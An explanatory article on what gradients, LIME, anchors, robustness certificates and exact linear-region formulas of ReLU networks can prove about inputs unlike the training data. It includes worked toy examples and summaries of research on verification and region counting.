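# What local explanations can and cannot certify about behavior on unfamiliar inputs

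## Local explanations, certificates and unfamiliar inputs

Local explanations and certificates both describe how a trained neural network behaves at or near a particular input. A local explanation is a simple description of that behavior, such as a slope, a fitted line or a short list of the features that decided the outcome. A certificate is a proof, computed on the actual model, that some property holds for every input in a stated set, most often a small neighborhood of the input. People usually compute both around training or test examples, because those are the inputs they have. A system in use also receives other inputs, some of them quite unlike the training data, and it is not obvious how much people can infer about those inputs from an explanation or certificate computed around a test example.

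### ReLU networks

Most of the exact results concern one type of network. A neural network passes its input, a list of numbers x, through successive layers of simple units. In a ReLU network (the name abbreviates "rectified linear unit") each hidden unit computes

max(0, w · x + b),

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. In deeper layers the outputs of the previous layer take the place of x. A unit is on when w · x + b is positive and off otherwise. The last layer only adds up weighted outputs. In a classifier it produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

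Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units, with output f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1). Below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and the output is x. Above 1, both are on and the output is 2 − x. The graph is flat, rises to a peak of 1 at x = 1, then falls. It is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of straight segments, and it bends only where a unit switches on or off. The activation pattern is the list of which units are on and off, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region.

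Larger networks do the same in thousands of dimensions. A ReLU network's output is linear across all inputs that leave the same units active (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*). Each such set of inputs forms a polytope, a region with flat sides. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) write out both a region's walls and its linear formula from the network's weights. A finite number of these regions covers the entire input space, including the parts with no training examples. So the network has an exact linear formula for every unfamiliar input too, though that formula may give poor predictions.

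### Three sorts of local explanation

The simplest local explanation is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one input feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the toy network, the gradient at x = 0.9 is 1. The slope remains exactly 1 until the peak at x = 1, then becomes −1.

A second approach fits a simple model to the complicated one. LIME, the best-known method of this sort, perturbs the input to generate nearby points, runs the network on them and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The coefficients then serve as measures of importance. *ABLE* (2025) sets two criteria for them: they should match the network close to the input (fidelity), and they should barely change when the input or the random sample does (stability of the explanation, which is different from stability of the prediction). The coefficients also depend on what counts as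 nearby, which someone has to choose. For x = 0.9 in the toy network, samples between 0.85 and 0.95 correctly give a slope of 1, while equally weighted samples spread evenly from 0 to 2 just as correctly give a flat line, as if x did not matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this choice among five assumptions that users of such methods rarely see, and concludes that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions.

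The third kind of explanation identifies a set of decisive features, such as a patch of pixels in an image. An anchor is a rule about some of the features, such as "x lies between 0.6 and 1.4", that defines a box around the input. Its precision is the probability that a point satisfying the rule gets the same class as the original input. If the toy network assigns the positive class wherever f(x) exceeds 0.5, this rule has precision 1 for an input at x = 0.9.

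On its own, a local explanation reveals very little about the model's other predictions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation narrows down the ways the model could label other points, given what the user already knew about it. A gradient does so if the user knows that the model is differentiable and has low gradients and curvature, but not if the user knows only that it is differentiable. Similarly, anchors narrow down a decision tree's other predictions when its depth is small, but not when the tree may be of any size. The theorems concern tabular data, but the reason behind them is general, because a slope at one point constrains nothing elsewhere unless something else limits how quickly the slope can change.

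### Certificates and the programs that compute them

A certificate supplies a limit of that kind. The set it covers is usually a norm ball, meaning all inputs within a distance ε of a chosen input x₀:

{x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}.

The norm defines distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for images, distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so the ball contains every image that differs from the original by at most ε at each pixel. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance. The goal is usually to prove that the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball.

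A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the standard definitions: a verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the program returns "true", and complete if the program returns "true" whenever the property holds. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. An engineer can still use an incomplete verifier, which only fails to confirm some true properties, but cannot rely on an unsound one.

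Many practical verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin (the winning class's score minus the highest other score) over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, no other class can win anywhere in the ball. If it is not, the property may still hold, because the bound may be loose, so the verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) has three possible answers: proved, counterexample found, and inconclusive. Branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each one, can make an incomplete method complete, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes. This takes more computing time, since complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. All these proofs apply to the network as a mathematical function, and Szász and colleagues show that a proof about exact arithmetic need not hold for the same network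 running in floating point on real hardware.

Certification takes less computation when a network's sensitivity has a known limit. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a given set. No piece of the toy network is steeper than 1, so L = 1 everywhere. At x = 1 the score is 0.5 above the threshold for the positive class, and it cannot fall faster than one unit per unit of input. Every input less than 0.5 away keeps the same class, so 0.5 is a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks designed around this idea, gives the radius for many classes as the margin divided by L, up to a factor that depends on the norm. It also points out that the attention layers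 in transformers, the architecture behind language models, have no such constant over the whole input space.

### Stability and correctness

A proof that the predicted class does not change within a ball around an input shows that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong at an input, a certificate guarantees only that it "remains confidently wrong throughout a neighborhood" of that input. Proving correctness would require the true answer at the time of prediction, and no current method comes close to supplying it.

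Certified classifiers can give wrong labels with valid certificates. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered a photograph of a black swan so subtly that it still looked natural, and a certified classifier labeled it a hook, with a large certified radius. Another of their altered images received a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. Both certificates were valid because every image within the stated distance got the same wrong label. This can also happen without an attacker. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) ran verifiers on ordinary pictures of traffic signs and counted "certified incorrect" signs separately. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that a classifier that returns one class for everything has a valid certificate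 at every input but is useless. They would prefer that people read a certificate only as a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class.

Even when a model classifies the original input correctly, a stable prediction can be wrong for nearby inputs. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an image of a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and overly stable models still predicted 3. They also found such changes within the proven radius of a certified model, where the proof guarantees that the model keeps predicting the old, now incorrect, digit. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only up to the distance at which the true label changes. Pixel distance poorly reflects what people see, and nobody has a general way to compute where the label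 changes.

### Four claims

Statements about a model differ in how much ground they cover. For a traffic-sign classifier, four claims of rising strength would be:

1. About one input: this photograph of a stop sign gets the label "stop".
2. About every input in a neighborhood: so does every image that differs from the photograph by at most ε at each pixel.
3. About most inputs drawn from a distribution: at least 95% of photographs taken the way the test photographs were taken get the right label.
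4. About every input in deployment: whatever the camera delivers in service, the label is right or the system declines to answer.

The claims are ordered by how far they reach, but a broader claim does not always imply a narrower one. A model that is right on 95% of photographs may still fail on images very close to a particular one. Conversely, an ε-ball around a photograph contains infinitely many images, but quite possibly no other photograph that anyone will ever take.

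The value of local evidence depends on what justifies extending it to other inputs. A sound verifier justifies extending a claim of stability from one input to its neighborhood, and sampling can justify extending claims to a distribution. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. It includes correctness because test inputs have labels. If the test inputs are a random sample, their certified accuracy estimates the same share for the distribution they were drawn from. That estimate does not automatically apply to the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use.

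*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that designers would like to know whether a network is robust in the ball around every possible input, that verifiers for this global property do not scale to the networks that local verifiers can handle, and that people commonly "estimate" it from the balls around a set of inputs. Such an estimate may be a reasonable summary of a test set, but it is not a proof about the inputs left out. A global guarantee also has to be defined carefully, because any classifier with more than one class has a boundary, and inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together. Cullen and colleagues therefore allow the model to abstain in their definition, which still guarantees only stability. It requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class unless the model abstains on at least one of them.

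### When the inputs shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs and labels in training and the distribution in deployment. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The causes it lists include blurred cameras, more fog than the designers planned for, and a software module that reports temperatures in Celsius to a system designed for Fahrenheit.

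The correct label for an input can also change. If a new law alters what a road sign means, the same image needs a different label. Every stability certificate remains valid, because it concerns only the model, but the model's unchanged predictions inside the certified balls become wrong. Many writers call this concept shift, although *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses that name for the appearance of new classes after training.

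New classes often come with a new source of inputs. In another example from Hodge and colleagues, a car built for the European market may meet a Chinese traffic sign, and the model may have no correct label for it. The model still returns a label, and a verifier may well certify that label. An input from the usual source can also be unfamiliar. A rare European sign is part of the intended use, but the model may never have learned it if it appears in only a few training images.

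These distinctions matter most to people who have to argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. For autonomous systems, the argument applies within an operational design domain, a description of the system and the environment it is meant for. A claim about every input in deployment then covers every input inside that domain, but Hodge and colleagues warn that in complex environments it is hard to tell when a system has left it.

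## What the exact linear formula at one input proves

In most models a gradient only approximates how the output responds to a change in the input. In a ReLU network the gradient is exact until some hidden unit switches on or off, and anyone with the weights can compute where that happens.

### Deriving the formula and its region

Take a network with two hidden layers. The first computes W₁x + b₁, where W₁ is a matrix of weights and b₁ a list of constants, and sets the negative entries to 0. For a given input, this has the same effect as multiplying by a matrix S₁ that has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros everywhere else. The second layer treats the result in the same way with W₂, b₂ and S₂, and the output layer applies W₃ and b₃ without a ReLU. Multiplying everything out gives

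f(z) = Vz + a,

where

V = W₃ S₂ W₂ S₁ W₁

a = W₃ S₂ W₂ S₁ b₁ + W₃ S₂ b₂ + b₃.

The formula holds at x and at every other input z with the same activation pattern, because they all share S₁ and S₂. More layers only add factors. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) write out the general case in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* and note that a single run of the network is enough to compute V and a. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that V is the matrix of gradients, with one row per output. Standard software computes these gradients, and a is then f(x) − Vx.

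The same multiplication, stopped at an earlier layer, gives the region. A unit's pre-activation is the number that enters its max(0, ·). While the units in earlier layers keep their states, the pre-activation of unit j is also linear:

uⱼ(z) = vⱼ · z + aⱼ.

A unit that is on at x stays on wherever this number is positive, and a unit that is off stays off wherever the number is negative. Each condition defines a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The region is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. It is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

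In deeper layers, the position of a wall depends on which earlier units are on. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a network that has two inputs, two units in its first hidden layer and four in its second. The first layer divides a square of inputs into four quadrants. The second layer divides one quadrant into 11 pieces and another into 5. It does not divide the quadrant where both first-layer units are off, because it receives the same numbers for every input there.

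*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) finds the same region without multiplying the matrices. It keeps separate variables for the input and output of every unit, writes linear constraints on all of them together, and projects the solutions onto the network's inputs. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that two regions with different activation patterns can share a formula. The formula always holds up to the region's boundary and, because of this sharing, may also hold beyond it.

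The distance from x to a single flat wall is the absolute pre-activation divided by the length of its gradient. The distance to the nearest region boundary is the smallest of these values:

d(x) = minⱼ |uⱼ(x)| / ‖vⱼ‖₂.

Some of the walls may never touch the region, but they do not affect the minimum, because any path from x to such a wall crosses a nearer one first. Croce and colleagues also prove the formula for other norms, with a matching change in how the gradient's length is measured.

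### A network with two inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and a single score whose sign decides the class:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = 2 h1 − 3 h2 + 1.

Its two walls, x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2, divide the plane into four regions.

| Units on | Region | Score |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 | −x1 + 5 x2 − 1 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 < x2 | 2 x1 + 2 x2 − 1 |
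| h2 only | x1 + x2 < 1, x1 > x2 | −3 x1 + 3 x2 + 1 |
| neither | x1 + x2 < 1, x1 < x2 | 1 |

At (1, 0.5) both pre-activations equal 0.5, so both units are on and the score is −1 + 2.5 − 1 = 0.5. Each pre-activation has a gradient of length √2, so both walls are 0.5/√2, or about 0.354, away. The score's gradient is (−1, 5), with length √26, so the formula first reaches zero at a distance of 0.5/√26, or about 0.098. This is well short of the walls, so the formula still matches the network there, and the network's score also reaches zero at about (1.02, 0.40) and nowhere closer. The largest valid certified radius for the sign of f is therefore about 0.098.

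If x2 rises to 1.5 while x1 stays at 1, the input crosses the boundary x1 = x2 and h2 switches off. The old formula gives 5.5 at (1, 1.5), but the network's score is 4. The coefficient of x1 has also changed from −1 to +2, so someone relying on the old formula would expect increasing x1 to lower the score, when it would raise it.

The point (100, 50), however, is in the same region as (1, 0.5), and the old formula and the network both give 149 there. The formula applies at any distance if no wall lies in between, and some regions, like this one, extend infinitely far.

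### What the formula leaves open

If an input changes by δ and stays in the region, the score changes by exactly V · δ, where V is the gradient, however large the change is and however many features it involves. Within the region, the explanation omits no interactions between features and has no sampling error.

The formula proves nothing about the score outside its region except that the score does not jump at the boundary. At (1, 1.5) the unit h2 is off, so its output weight of −3 does not appear in the local formula 2 x1 + 2 x2 − 1. If that weight were −3,000, the formula and the region's boundaries would be the same, but the score would fall steeply once x1 exceeded x2. Two networks can therefore agree throughout a region and differ by any amount outside it. Someone with all the weights can also compute the neighboring region's formula, but that is a separate calculation.

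An exact formula also does not show whether the output is right. Dethise and Canini, in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, trained a small network to imitate a function of five inputs that they had written. The function depended on only some of the inputs in each quarter of the input space they displayed. The network's exact coefficients mostly matched this design, but in several regions an irrelevant input had a larger weight than a relevant one. The coefficients described the network correctly, but the network had learned the function imperfectly. They could see the errors only because they knew the true function.

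Sudjianto and colleagues found that large networks have regions containing only one training example, or examples of only one class, and they call this a critical issue. The coefficients in such a region are exact, but there is little nearby data for checking whether they make sense.

### Certificates from the region's geometry

The calculation at (1, 0.5) works for classifiers in general. In *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, Singla and Feizi (2019) compute the distance from an input to the nearest wall of its region and the distance to the nearest point where the local formula would make another class win. The smaller distance is a certified radius, which they call the simplex certificate. Within this radius, the formula is exact because no wall has been crossed, and it gives the same winner because its decision boundary has not been reached. Croce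 and colleagues had published the same result a few months earlier and added that when the decision boundary is nearer than the wall, the radius is exactly the distance to the closest input with another class.

When the wall is nearer than the point where the local formula reaches zero, the certified radius can be far too small. At (1, 1.5) the wall is 0.354 away, so the certified radius is 0.354, but the nearest input with a negative score is about 1.08 away. Ignoring the wall would be worse, because the local formula reaches zero only at a distance of 1.41, and a certificate with that radius would wrongly cover inputs with negative scores.

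The main advantage of this method is speed. Singla and Feizi's algorithm needs only one pass through the network, because it collects the walls as it carries the linear formula from layer to layer. For a digit classifier with layers of 1,024 units, they report that it took 0.0037 seconds, compared with 0.7 to 1.3 seconds for three existing methods. For a seven-layer network on small color photographs, they report 0.04 seconds, compared with 13 to 21 seconds. They took the other methods' times from earlier papers, so differences in hardware or code may account for part of the gap. Croce and colleagues found that their version gave slightly smaller radii than two slower methods.

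Singla and Feizi checked how tight the certificates were by comparing them with attacks, which search for a nearby input that changes the class. The distance to the nearest such input is at least the certified distance and at most the distance an attack finds. On some handwritten digits, these two bounds were close.

Another certificate, for networks with one hidden layer, extends past the first wall. It uses a single upper limit on the score's slope that holds across all activation patterns. In every example tested, this limit was so loose that the certificate gave a smaller radius than the simplex certificate. Crossing walls helps only with tighter limits on the slope, which local Lipschitz bounds are meant to provide.

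### Training networks to have larger regions

Walls usually lie very close to the data in ordinary networks, so a formula that is exact up to the nearest wall covers little. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, train networks to push the walls away. Directly rewarding the distance |uⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖ to the nearest wall makes training difficult, because the reward involves a ratio and depends on only one unit at a time. They instead add a penalty for many units at once,

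‖vⱼ‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |uⱼ|),

where C sets the balance between the two parts. The penalty is small when the unit's gradient is small and its pre-activation is at least 1 in absolute value. Both make the distance larger. The penalty does not use the labels, which affect only the ordinary part of the training loss.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the median ℓ2 distance to the nearest wall rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 while accuracy stayed at 98%. It reached 0.0297 in a network with 97% accuracy. These distances are still small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one gray level moves an image by 0.0039. At the ordinary network's median distance of 0.0006, the ball around a digit contains no other image that an 8-bit file can store. At 0.0297, it includes images that differ from the digit by one gray level in up to 57 pixels.

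The number of regions that the 10,000 test images occupied also fell, from 10,000 in the ordinary network to 9,986 and then 8,523. In the network with 98% accuracy, all images that shared a region had the same label. In the network with 97% accuracy, some regions contained different digits that look similar, such as a 1 and a 7. A larger region makes an explanation valid for more inputs, but those inputs can have different labels.

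The penalty requires the gradient of every hidden unit, which is slow to compute. An ordinary training step took 1.3 milliseconds, and a step with the full penalty took 312 milliseconds by the usual method. Lee and colleagues reduced this to 27 milliseconds by fixing the activation pattern, which makes the network linear. They then fed it an all-zero input and inputs with a single 1, and subtracted the all-zero result from each of the others to get all the gradients at once. When they used only three randomly chosen input features per step, the time fell to 3 milliseconds, with similar accuracy and distances.

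Results were weaker at a larger scale. For a network with 18 layers and photographs of about 270,000 numbers each, the distances took too much computation to calculate, so Lee and colleagues only sampled how much the gradient changed near each image. The median of the largest change they found fell by about 6%, which is evidence of a slightly more stable gradient but does not certify it.

A certified gradient does not guarantee a stable prediction. Lee and colleagues stress that a gradient can be constant over a wide area and still be large, so a small change in the input may change the predicted class without leaving the linear region. Croce and colleagues therefore train networks with a penalty for points close to the decision boundary, as well as for points close to the edges of their linear region. They could then compute the exact distance to the nearest change of class for up to 99%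 of test points on some datasets.

### Exact explanations for people

The formula and its walls together fully explain the output within a region, and several researchers have tried to present them in a usable form. Dethise and Canini use an optimization solver to find every region within a user-chosen range. They applied it to Pensieve, a network that selects the quality of streaming video from 25 inputs. They varied two inputs, the amount of buffered video and the network speed, and kept the other 23 at their averages. The map showed that Pensieve jumps from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and never selects the 1,200 setting in between. The map is exact for those two inputs, but Pensieve might still select the 1,200 setting when the other 23 take different values. Their examples took between seconds and a few minutes, and they state that the method does not work for vision or language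 models.

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) is concerned with safety assurance for autonomous systems. Many explanation methods replace the network with a simpler model, and the paper objects that explaining the simpler model cannot guarantee the safety of the original. It instead explains an output by listing the inequalities that define the region and make the chosen class win there, after a linear program has removed the redundant ones. For the two-input network at (1, 0.5), the list would be x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 and −x1 + 5 x2 > 1. Together these guarantee a positive score, but they are not all necessary. At (1, 1.5) the second inequality fails and the score is still positive, so reading "x1 > x2" as a cause of the classification would be a mistake.

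To answer "why not the other class?", Woods and colleagues flip the states of units, one at a time and then in larger groups, until they find a region containing inputs that the network assigns to the other class. No input in the region around (1, 1.5) has a negative score. Switching h1 off makes the score always 1, but switching h2 on allows negative scores, so the answer is that x1 is less than x2. The search minimizes the number of switched units, which does not necessarily minimize the change in the input. In the worst case the computation doubles with every additional unit, although they expect the search to stop early in practice. They also concede that the lists of inequalities are long and hard to read, and they have not yet tested them on users.

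Some newer methods omit part of the exact formula to make the explanation easier to read. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the units that contribute most to the predicted class. In the paper's small example, the exact formula at the input (1, 4) is −2 x1 + 5, so x2 has no effect. The pathwise explanation drops one of the active units and leaves −x1 + x2 + 1, in which x2 appears to support the prediction. Lim and colleagues consider this clearer because the dropped unit favors the other class, but increasing x2 slightly would not change the score.

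Their method does have experimental support on photographs. When they added pixels to an image in order of importance, their ranking restored the prediction faster than the exact gradient's ranking did, scoring 0.936 against 0.822. But that test involves changes that extend far beyond a single region, and the gradient is only guaranteed to be exact within one. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) also finds the exact gradient too noisy to be useful on photographs. To approximate an average over nearby inputs, it replaces the on/off states with gradual ones when computing the explanation, while leaving the network's predictions unchanged. Substituting this explanation for the gradient in four existing procedures, with no other changes, improved scores in 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks and five measures. But the explanation is no longer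 the network's formula in any particular region.

For language models, "locally linear" can mean something much weaker. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes the nonlinear parts of a model at their values for one text. This gives a linear map that reproduces the output with a relative error of about one in a million. The method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but each map is valid only for its own text, not for nearby inputs. Similarly, freezing one factor of x · x at x = 3 gives 3x, which has the correct value of 9 at that point but a slope of 3 instead of 6. A ReLU network's formula has both the correct value and the correct slope until the input reaches the boundary of its linear region.

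## How many linear regions there are and how many the data reach

Each formula is guaranteed only in its own region, so formulas computed at n inputs cover at most n regions, and fewer if some inputs share a region. In Lee and colleagues' ordinary digit network, all 10,000 test images lay in different regions. The fraction of a network's regions that such a set of formulas covers depends on how many regions the network has in total.

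### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit puts one flat wall across the whole input space, and the regions are the pieces between the walls. With two inputs the walls are lines in a plane. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones at up to k − 1 points. These points cut it into k pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Two lines therefore make at most 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 regions, as in the two-input network above. For m units and d inputs the maximum is

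C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this result from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky about arrangements of flat walls.

With 100 units, the sum is 5,051 for two inputs and about 1.9 × 10¹³ for 10 inputs. With 100 or more inputs it reaches 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so every activation pattern can occur. Computing the formula at a million points in the 10-input network's input space would cover at most one region in 19 million.

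Ordinary one-layer networks reach this maximum whenever their walls are in general position (roughly, no walls are parallel and no more than d of them meet at one point). Random weights almost always meet that condition. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained networks with five inputs and one layer of 16 units and found an average of 6,884.87 regions; the formula gives a maximum of 6,885.

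They also trained a network with eight inputs and one layer of 128 units to predict California house prices. They judged listing all its regions intractable and stopped the search after 8 million. By the formula, such a network has about 1.5 × 10¹² regions, so the search covered roughly one in 190,000. The 10,000 training points they sampled could have added at most 10,000 more regions.

### How depth can multiply the regions

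In a deeper network, one layer can fold the input space so that several parts of it produce the same values. Whatever the later layers compute from those values is repeated in each part. The toy network f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1) is such a fold. Between 0 and 2, its graph is symmetric about the peak at x = 1, so x and 2 − x give the same output.

If a second pair of units receives 2f(x) instead of x, the result rises and falls twice between 0 and 2, giving four linear pieces. A third pair makes eight. Ten layers of two units produce 1,024 pieces between 0 and 2, while a single layer with the same 20 units can produce at most 21 over the entire real line.

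Montúfar and colleagues apply such folds to every input separately. For d inputs and L layers of n units each, where n is at least d, they prove that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) · [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Arranging 100 units in five layers of 20, with 10 inputs, gives at least 6.8 × 10¹⁷ regions. That is about 35,000 times the maximum for the same units in a single layer. If n and d stay fixed and n is at least 2d, the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers.

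The bound describes weights chosen to produce many regions. Montúfar and colleagues note that a sufficiently small change to these weights leaves at least as many regions, so random weights have some chance, perhaps a very small one, of reaching the bound. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) made a larger change to a similar folding network, whose output is a sawtooth. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

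### Region counts in ordinary networks

Hanin and Rolnick proved that when weights are random rather than designed, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units, whatever the network's depth. A boundary on the line is a point where some unit's pre-activation crosses zero, so a unit creates many boundaries only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times. If its slopes are moderate, the pre-activation cannot make many large swings along the segment. It could make many small ones, but a random bias is unlikely to put zero within the narrow range of values they share. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of boundaries, whether it is in the first layer or a late one.

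In one experiment, researchers trained networks to classify MNIST digits and counted the exact number of linear regions along lines through the origin (an all-black image) and a random training example. Before training, the count was very close to the number of units in the network. It fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and never moved far from its starting value.

The average distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with 192 units. Individual distances varied by many orders of magnitude. Training and test images gave similar results to random points, so training had not left the data unusually far from region boundaries.

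All of these networks were small and fully connected, with accuracies between 95% and 98%, and Hanin and Rolnick left harder tasks to later work. The theorem applies to trained networks only while the slopes and the spread of the biases stay within limits, and training does not guarantee that they will.

A second paper by the same authors extends the result from lines to the whole input space. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bound the average number of regions per unit of volume by

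(T · N)^d / d!

for N units and d inputs, where T is a constant that depends on the slopes and biases but not directly on the depth. They expect the total over the whole space to be at most about N^d / d!, which is roughly the one-layer figure. For 100 units and 10 inputs this is 2.8 × 10¹³. That is far below the 6.8 × 10¹⁷ that folding can achieve, but it still far exceeds the size of any training set.

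The bound is also much weaker for images. When a network has fewer units than inputs, as with 192 units and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the theorem gives only 2^N, the number of conceivable activation patterns for N units. For such networks, the evidence for "few" regions comes from counts along lines and in planes. In planes through the origin and two training images, the count began near N²/2 and changed little during training.

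To test whether a harder task makes a network use more regions, Hanin and Rolnick replaced some of the digit labels with random ones, which the network could only memorize. The number of regions rose slightly with the share of random labels but always stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value.

Gaines and Bi's complete counts agree with this. They trained networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units to separate clusters of artificial data, and these networks had about 5 million regions on average. A single layer with the same 64 units would have 8.3 million, so the extra depth did not increase the count in these networks, although folding could have produced at least 99 billion regions.

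### Definitions and the difficulty of counting

Published counts of linear regions do not always use the same definition of a region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use and showed that they can give different counts for the same network. Their example is a network with two inputs and six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

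| Name | What counts as one region | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, leaving out lines and points | 5 |
| Convex region | A convex piece with one formula, when the space is divided into as few such pieces as possible | 4 |
| Open connected region | The largest connected open set with one formula | 3 |
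| Closed connected region | The largest connected closed set with one formula, even if only a line joins its parts | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with one formula, connected or not | 3 |

In any network, the number of regions never increases from one row to the next. The choice of definition affects what share of the regions an exact formula covers. For example, computing −y at one input covers one of seven regions by the first definition and one of three by the last.

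Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard whichever definition one uses, even with a single hidden layer. It is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists. The binomial formula does not contradict this, because it is exact only for walls in general position. The hard cases are networks in which many walls meet at the same point, and the number of regions depends on exactly how they meet.

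With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard under the last four definitions. Under the first two, the answer is obvious, since any first-layer unit that responds to the input creates two patterns. The proof turns a logical puzzle with n true-or-false variables into a network with n inputs. If the puzzle has no solution, the network's output is 0 everywhere. If it has one, the output rises above 0 only in a small box around the corner of the unit cube that represents the solution. The cube has 2ⁿ corners, so someone could sample many inputs, find an output and gradient of 0 at every one, and still miss the box.

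For networks with three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate the number of regions within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1, again under the last four definitions. They also show that counting can be hard even when a network has relatively few regions. These are worst-case results about networks they constructed for the proofs. Networks trained on data may be easier, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms that exploit this.

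### Every region between two inputs

Listing all of a network's linear regions is usually infeasible, but a computer can list every region along a straight line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, presents a method called ExactLine that takes two inputs, such as a training example and a new input, and divides the segment between them into pieces on which the network is linear.

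The method works through the network one layer at a time. Along the segment, the pre-activation of each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate. If it starts at u and ends at u′, and the two values have opposite signs, it reaches zero at a fraction u / (u − u′) of the way along. The crossings of all the units, sorted by position, divide the segment into pieces. The first layer is linear within each piece, so its output there is also a straight segment. The same step then applies to the second layer.

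In the two-input network of the previous section, the pre-activation of h1 goes from 0.5 to −1 along the segment from (1, 0.5) to (−1, 1), reaching zero a third of the way. The pre-activation of h2 goes from 0.5 to −2, reaching zero a fifth of the way. These two points divide the segment into three pieces. The score rises from 0.5 to 1.4 on the first piece, falls to 1 on the second, and stays at 1 on the third. It stays positive throughout, which proves that the predicted class is the same at every point between the two inputs.

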